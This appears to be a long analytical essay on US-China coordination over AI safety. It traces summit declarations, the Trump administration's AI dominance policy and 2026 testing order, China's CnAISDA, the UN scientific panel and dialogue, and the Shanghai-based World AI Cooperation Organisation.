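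Britain said it refused to sign because the text was too weak on security. A broadcast report that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reposted gives a similar account, in which the British government was annoyed that the declaration ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley about the risks of smarter-than-human systems. One reason to doubt this explanation is that a person close to the British government told the press the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. And signing a weak text would not have stopped Britain from pursuing a stronger one elsewhere.

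Still, a government can refuse to sign a statement like this one without opposing coordination. Britain also refused, though it had held the first safety summit and created one of the first two government institutes for testing frontier models. The American refusal alone therefore doesn't prove hostility to coordination, but Vance's speech supplies the additional evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing had both signed before

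Fifteen months earlier, both governments had endorsed a text that directly addressed catastrophic risk. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and "issues of control" as sources of danger, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing.

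The Bletchley declaration was not binding either. Its signatories resolved to build policies on these risks "across our countries", but recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances, which left each government free to decide how much to do. But the declaration did record a shared view of the danger, which the Paris text did not repeat.

The United States signed the stronger Bletchley declaration under President Biden, which also limits what its refusal to sign in Paris can prove about the country. The American position changed with a new administration and might change back under the next one, or sooner.

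China attended the Seoul summit of May 2024 but was not among the governments that promised there to build a network of safety institutes. Nor was it one of the network's ten founding members when the network first met in San Francisco that November, though some Chinese experts joined the meetings as individuals. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports that observers could not tell whether China was absent because Beijing had been slow to set up an institute or because the organisers had wanted only "like-minded" partners. It would be unfair to count China's absence as a refusal without knowing whether anyone invited it to join.

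### What China brought to Paris

Beijing sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special envoy. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, describes the delegation as high-level but "quite low-key". According to the business news site PYMNTS, Zhang offered to work with other countries on AI security and spoke of a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Before the meeting, Digital Watch's *China looks to build consensus on AI at Global Summit* said the American delegation would reportedly include no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute.

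China's more interesting contribution was the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event on 11 February. It presented itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain, America and elsewhere. It is a network of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a state-linked technical think tank.

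The document that CnAISDA handed out went much further than the declaration China had just signed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints it in English and Chinese. The document proposes scientific agreement on red lines, and "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also calls for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The Chinese version is a little softer, since it asks for early warnings but does not mention thresholds. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect the different audiences.

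Some of the people involved are sincerely worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who helped build the association, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Singer and colleagues regard the launch as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risk for years, but suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

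The association's resources support that suspicion. Britain's institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests frontier models. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. Its main function was to represent China abroad. Its exact relationship to the government was unclear, although Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its public champion, wrote that it had government support.

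Some progress followed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that the Shanghai laboratory, one of the eight members, published a framework for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, using software from the British institute. Chinese companies also renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second. The article concludes that the association had by then taken "little substantive action" against risks on a global scale.

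Washington made contact harder in March 2025 by putting another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Purely scientific contact remained legal, but according to the follow-up, the listing will probably discourage that too.

Any serious negotiation would have exposed a tension in the Chinese position. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing very capable ones could be catastrophic. Many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so a rule that stopped dangerous models from spreading, as CnAISDA's own document proposes, could cost Chinese companies a good deal. It would have been useful to learn whether Beijing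 would accept such a rule, but nobody in Paris asked it to.

### The American signature in New Delhi

India held the next summit in February 2026, and this time the United States signed the declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which quotes the Indian government's release, lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia among the endorsing countries. The first count was 86 countries and two international organisations. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later put the total at 91.

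| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Refused | Endorsed |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries and two regional bodies at first | 86 countries and two organisations at first |

Trump was president on the last two occasions, so his administration does not refuse all international texts on AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the American endorsement "noteworthy" for this reason.

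It is less clear why Washington signed. The New Delhi text was easy to accept. According to the copy in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), it has seven pillars, among them economic growth, access to AI resources and "secure and trusted AI", and its guidelines are "voluntary and non-binding". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The American delegation had also come to promote exports of American AI, and a declaration about spreading the technology widely suited that aim.

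But the Paris text was voluntary too, and the New Delhi one uses some of the same vocabulary that Washington reportedly objected to in 2025. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as "inclusive, human-centric AI development", and the declaration calls for more international cooperation. So Washington's objection in Paris may not have been only to the wording. In February 2025 the administration was three weeks old, was still writing its AI policy, and wanted to make a point about European regulation. A year later it had something to sell and less need to make that point.

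### How much a signature is worth

The three declarations support a limited version of the advocates' claim. Beijing has been more dependable than Washington in signing shared statements, the weakest form of agreement. The United States did refuse to sign in Paris, and because signing would have required almost nothing of it, the refusal reflected attitude more than any practical objection.

The signatures are much weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a government would accept a real limit on its AI companies. Suppose also that a government that would accept such a limit would sign a text that requires nothing of it 95 times in 100, while one that would never accept the limit would sign 90 times in 100. One signature raises the analyst's estimate from 0.30 to 0.31, and three raise it to only 0.34. One refusal lowers it from 0.30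 to 0.18.

These numbers make a refusal look rather more damaging than it was, because they leave out governments that refuse a text for being too weak, as Britain claimed to. They also apply to both countries, so hawks who dismiss China's three signatures as easy gestures should not give Washington much credit for signing in New Delhi, and advocates who discount the American signature there should also discount the Chinese one in Paris. The CnAISDA document is slightly better evidence of Chinese willingness than the Paris signature, because it discusses catastrophic risk when the summit's hosts had mostly dropped the subject, but it came from a body with no budget and uncertain authority to speak for the government.

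## The American turn to AI dominance in 2025

Vance's speech in Paris drew on a policy that President Trump began putting in writing on his first day in office. Between January and July 2025, his administration revoked Biden's main order on AI, made "dominance" the official goal, and published a plan to reach it. The plan is relevant to *a*, the chance that Washington makes Beijing a serious offer, because it covers what the administration wanted from other countries as well as from American companies.

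### From revocation to a plan

On 20 January 2025 Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions in a single order. One of them was Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump justified the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason that concerned AI.

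Trump issued a replacement three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. In the order, he mentioned only two faults in AI systems, "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas", and did not mention China.

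The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the writers were White House science director Michael Kratsios, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. They published it on 23 July 2025. In the opening, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), they say the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predict that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

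The diplomacy chapter of AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several technical bodies, and objects that too many of their efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to press these bodies for rules that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

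Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* argues that regulation apparently annoyed the administration more than Chinese influence did. The passage supports that reading, since only its complaint about surveillance standards concerns China. The Plan favored staying in these bodies and arguing, although American diplomats later took a harder line at the United Nations.

The same chapter contains no proposal for talks with Beijing, even about accidents. It offers American chips, models and standards to any country that joins "America's AI alliance". In a separate order that day, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Tech* (2025), Trump added that other countries should also adopt American "governance models". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that partners appear in the Plan mostly as potential customers or as obstacles. China's own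 plan, published the same month, named no other country, according to Just Security. That was more tactful but required no concession from Beijing.

### The testing that survived

The administration kept more of Biden's safety work than its language suggests. The Commerce Department's safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Plan put it in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was also to look for back doors in Chinese models and check how closely those models follow the Communist Party's talking points.

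The Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood". It calls for the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on explaining how models work and keeping them under control. It would also require every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The Plan says this requirement should be enforceable because voluntary promises are too weak. Although the Plan is mostly about removing rules, this would be a binding rule against a catastrophic danger, but it would apply to laboratories and not to AI companies.

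The official reason for testing was that America leads, so the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will have. On this view, a test gives warning of those dangers but is little help in deciding whether the developer should slow down. Still, Washington kept the staff and methods it would need for joint testing with another government. The Plan calls for work with allies and partners on biosecurity, but it gives China no such role.

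### How the race became the standard answer

Fear of losing to China is older than this administration, and companies did a great deal to spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from May 2026, draws largely on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They followed the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns. The article's examples include these:

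| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | No American restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign with money from the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests before release |
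| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the Action Plan | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | The American Edge Project, with money from Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws |

Altman told the officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Plan and tied every proposal to the country. That August one of OpenAI's founders and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund. It raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Samm Sacks, the researcher who urged the two presidents to acknowledge shared risks, called it an open secret in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", "you can get it done".

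Officials used the argument in the same way. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and David Sacks said the release proved Trump right because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". When the Plan came out, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). A Meta executive, quoted in TRT World's *What's Trump’s AI action plan*, welcomed the Plan as help in a "fierce competition with China".

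These examples prove that companies used the race to argue against rules, but not that lobbying caused the policy. Several of Trump's AI appointees had come from the same circle of investors and companies, and may have needed no persuading. The companies' argument could also be true even if they profit from it. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, paid for two of the research bodies that shaped the Biden government's view of China.

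Biden's officials also believed in the race, and they responded by restricting China's supply of chips. The article, citing WIRED, lists Tarun Chhabra among the people behind those restrictions, and he later led the American delegation in Geneva. So belief in a race did not prevent Washington from proposing talks. The Trump administration added a different idea of winning. David Sacks said America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Officials who think this way have little reason to offer a limit on AGI, whether or not they trust Beijing.

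### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of the policy start from the fact that America leads in AI. According to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the administration believes that the freedom to innovate and invest is the key to winning. Supporters argue that private companies built the American lead, so the government should remove whatever slows them. The leading country would then get the economic and military benefits and have the most influence over global standards. If authoritarian governments would otherwise write those standards, this is a serious argument that somebody worried about AI safety could accept.

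Leading in AI also helps the United States defend itself. If dangerous abilities appear first in American models, officials have some months to repair software or tighten DNA screening before a hostile government or a terrorist gets a similar model. Limits on American AI development would take away those months. This is the main version of the claim that limits on the leader help the follower.

The claim is sound if America adopts a limit alone. McGuire estimates that America is eight months ahead. If American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies carried on, the lead would fall to about two months. If both stopped, it would stay at about eight, or somewhat less if Chinese engineers spent the pause studying what the Americans had already built. A supporter of the policy therefore needs another reason to reject a joint pause, for example that Beijing would cheat without being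 caught. David Sacks criticized Biden's order because nobody had asked whether China would do the same, and that criticism supports asking.

The official goal of dominance creates a harder problem than the argument about followers. A government that wants dominance would lose from a common ceiling that China could still reach, and would gain only safety from a freeze at present levels. It would prefer terms that keep America well ahead permanently, which Beijing has little reason to accept. The goal of dominance therefore lowers *a* for the terms that China might accept.

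### One race or several

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, disputes that there is one race with one winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) he divides the competition into the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. By his figures, American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, but the two countries' best models already differ very little on everyday tasks such as translation or routine code. He expects each country to lead in some fields, which he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity, and thinks Washington should compete for the long term while working with China on shared risks.

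Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, goes further. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says there is no finish line at all, and recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He puts the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two or three months, down from more than a year, even though Washington was tightening its chip controls throughout. (He is wrong that the American plan never mentions China.)

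Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If AI is a stag hunt, reassurance and regular contact might be enough for an agreement. But Graylin concedes that the national security side of AI is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and limits on frontier models belong mostly to that side. His comparison therefore works better for trade and standards than for a pause.

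Some evidence suggests that Beijing has different aims. According to the *Transformer* article, China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says this fits the Party's practical view of the technology. The article adds that the government has made no move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. If Beijing's aims do differ, an American slowdown would be less likely to give China AGI first, and Beijing would give up less by accepting a limit on AGI than hawks assume.

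But China's apparent lack of interest in AGI may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital to stake everything on ever larger models. Those companies might change course if they got the chips, a concern similar to Remler's doubt about the Geneva delegates. China's current strategy is therefore a weak guide to what Beijing would give up permanently.

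Talk of a race also has effects in China. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that treating China only as a rival may win agreement in Washington but risks leaving less room for practical cooperation. Xiao's evidence that Beijing is open to cooperation consists largely of policy documents and unofficial dialogues, which require little of Beijing. Samm Sacks heard a more specific remark in Shanghai in July 2025, when a Chinese participant at a meeting said the Plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If there are many such people, American language has lowered *c* as well as expressing a low *a*.

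### How fixed is the policy?

The advocates' claim can guide action only if Washington's position can change. The best evidence that it can comes from the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built a model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Mythos partly inspired a new order on AI safety, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May.

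Trump called off the signing that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his post, and from other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

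Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and decides which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may give the government early access to those models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
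3. Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners, so that operators of important infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The scheme is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using it to create a licence or permit for new models. He also kept the phrase "global AI dominance". Cameron nevertheless calls the order a "fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach. That seems too strong, because CAISI was already testing models and the new threshold covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is more measured, noting that a voluntary order can still build substantial institutions. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August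 but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

American politics beyond the White House is less united than the Plan suggests. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, while the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026 members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, holding a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States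 set the global standard".

The companies are divided too. On 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures and in the same month that Trump rejected a slowdown, six companies signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility thanks to Trump.

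So the policy can change, and one alarming model was enough to change it within a few months. But every step was towards domestic testing rather than a limit or an offer to China. Although CAISI's methods could be the basis for common testing, the NSA is unlikely to show Beijing classified tests of offensive cyber ability. The cancelled signing also suggests that a few well-placed executives can weaken even a voluntary scheme. That gives advocates a reason to try to persuade the companies as well as the government, as Krueger's plan would by starting with the companies' leaders.

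Because American policy is easy to change, Chinese officials also have grounds to question whether Washington would keep an agreement, as hawks do about Beijing. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with one line in a long list, and a later president could revoke an arrangement with China just as quickly if it rested only on an executive order.

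## United Nations bodies on AI and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

The American AI Action Plan called for US diplomats to stay in international bodies and argue there against burdensome rules. Two months after its release, an official who had helped write it told the United Nations that Washington rejected global governance of AI altogether. Beijing supported the two AI bodies the UN was setting up, and a year later it founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. Advocates of coordination can fairly call the American position a plain refusal, but it is harder to say what, if anything, the refusal prevented.

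### A panel and a yearly meeting

According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, advisers to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the two UN bodies in September 2024: a scientific panel on AI, similar to the ones that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy meeting that would draw on the panel's work. Governments committed to both later that month. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus in August 2025.

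American diplomats could have voted against the two bodies that day, and they were willing to vote no. In the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

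The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Each year they publish a report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, based on existing research. The panel's mandate does not require companies to let members examine their AI models.

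The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, academics and campaigners also attend. It covers safe development, the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. Governments kept military AI off the agenda. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

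### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, who co-wrote the Action Plan, spoke at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. He rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". At the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "unilateralism and protectionism", attacked American technology barriers, and called for international standards set by consensus. CSIS reports that the United States was the only country to push back and that it stayed away from the launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

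Kratsios's second remark is stronger evidence than his first that *a*, the chance of a serious American offer, was low in 2025, at least for the upper rungs of the ladder. In the first, he objected to international bodies, but a government could hold that view and still make a deal directly with Beijing. In the second, he dismissed the main reason for making any such deal.

Washington had earlier been more willing to work with international bodies, even under Trump. His first administration endorsed AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2020 helped found the Global Partnership on AI. In 2024 Biden's diplomats led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that China co-sponsored.

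The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The American representative asked for a recorded vote and objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

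The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. The European Union's representative welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Israel, Norway, South Korea and others joined.

Being outvoted does not show that the United States was wrong, and voting yes required no sacrifice from the other 117 countries. But the stated American objection does not fit the panel well, because the panel summarises research and cannot regulate or stifle anything. The American vote makes more sense if Washington was worried about where the reports might lead, for instance if governments later cited them as grounds for common rules. If so, Washington was objecting to an early step towards an agreement as well as to the UN's role in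 one.

### Two delegations in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part "at the working level", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Trump administration officials as "notably absent" from the larger AI summit held in the same building that week. Both accounts can be right if Capelouto meant the officials who make policy.

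China sent what Capelouto calls a "massive delegation" of officials and executives. Its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on unequal access to AI. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI and to focus on helping countries develop their own capacity. In Xinhua's short account he mentioned safety only in passing, but the session was not about safety. Downstairs, in the room of a Chinese-led group of countries, dozens of Chinese speakers recommended open-source models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere.

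In an initiative more relevant to frontier AI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, that week invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models. This belongs on the common-testing rung, higher than anything the American delegation proposed in Geneva, but joining is voluntary and no government has to show a rival its results.

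China's emphasis on capacity-building was popular with other governments, since it offered most of them what they had asked for. In the consultations before the session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the other groups put safety first. Given those priorities, a forum of 193 governments is an unlikely place to negotiate a limit on frontier models, whatever the Americans do there.

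The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, was more direct about the dangers. Its members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They warned that by the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs recommended no policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

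Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building and into safety. They also noted that the Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### What Beijing asks for

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan's opening, in a translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. The plan makes the UN the main forum for governing AI.

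On safety, the Plan calls on countries to develop AI together while ensuring its "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that President Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai a year later to safety. He was more specific than the Plan, urging countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI "always under human control". A country could do all of this without limiting how capable its models become. Still, Xi took runaway AI much more seriously than the Geneva delegates who treated it as an academic question in 2024, and his speeches carry more authority in China than any delegate's remarks.

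In Chinese usage, sovereignty means first that each government decides how to use and regulate AI on its own territory, an idea that goes back to a Chinese initiative of 2023. In Geneva, Jia added a right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides", which is clearly a complaint about Washington. In the Atlantic Council's analysis, Beijing uses the word to mean state control of data and computing power, and uses UN forums to bend international rules towards that model.

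Sovereignty is a bigger problem for a verified pause than for anything the UN has discussed, because inspectors in data centres would intrude on a government's control of its own technology. A government that has made sovereignty a principle will find it awkward to admit them. The American representative also invoked sovereignty when opposing a panel that has no inspection powers.

The third theme is access for poorer countries, to which Beijing has made specific offers. It will provide 5,000 training places over five years, according to Caixin Global (2026). It will also set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and extend its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. These offers are useful to poor countries, and they also create customers for Chinese models and sympathy for the Chinese case against export controls. In the Shanghai speech, Xi asked countries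 to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

### The organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is the main institution to come out of this programme. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Guterres attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

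The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Eight more countries had signed by early August, bringing the total to 37, according to the full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Seven of the eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. Any state may join, so the complaint in the Washington Examiner column *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) that China had "left out the United States" is overstated.

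According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, one of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI's risks jointly and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, helping members build capacity, coordinating their rules and technical standards, and encouraging an open-source ecosystem. It will deal only with civilian AI. None of the functions he lists involves testing models, inspecting data centres, reporting accidents or punishing developers. The only specific duty he mentions for members is to pay their annual contributions.

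| Body | Who takes part | What it does | What it can require of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publishes a yearly report on existing research | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and others | Meets to discuss governance | Nothing |
| WAICO | 37 signatories by early August 2026 | Training, matching supply with demand, common standards | Nothing so far |

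The last entry includes "so far" because WAICO might acquire more power. Magliveras thinks its Council, on which every member has a seat, could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. The Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A meeting needs two-thirds of the members, so if all 37 signatories joined, 25 could meet and 17 of them could carry a decision. The other members could therefore outvote China, but most of them have joined for Chinese training and technology, and they seem unlikely to use their votes to restrain the companies that supply it.

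The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first founding member to ratify, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counts 38 founding members in total.

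WAICO's support for open-source AI adds to a tension already visible in Paris, where China's new safety association asked for the power to stop dangerous models from spreading. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably recall them. WAICO's members could encourage open-source development and still agree not to publish models above a certain level of danger, but WAICO has no such rule. Xi told the Shanghai audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source".

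### Where the two countries' documents agree

The documents that the United States and China write for domestic use suggest that their official speeches at the UN exaggerate the distance between them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies release with new models. About two-thirds of the documents are Chinese. The study excludes international declarations in order to focus on what each country tells its own people.

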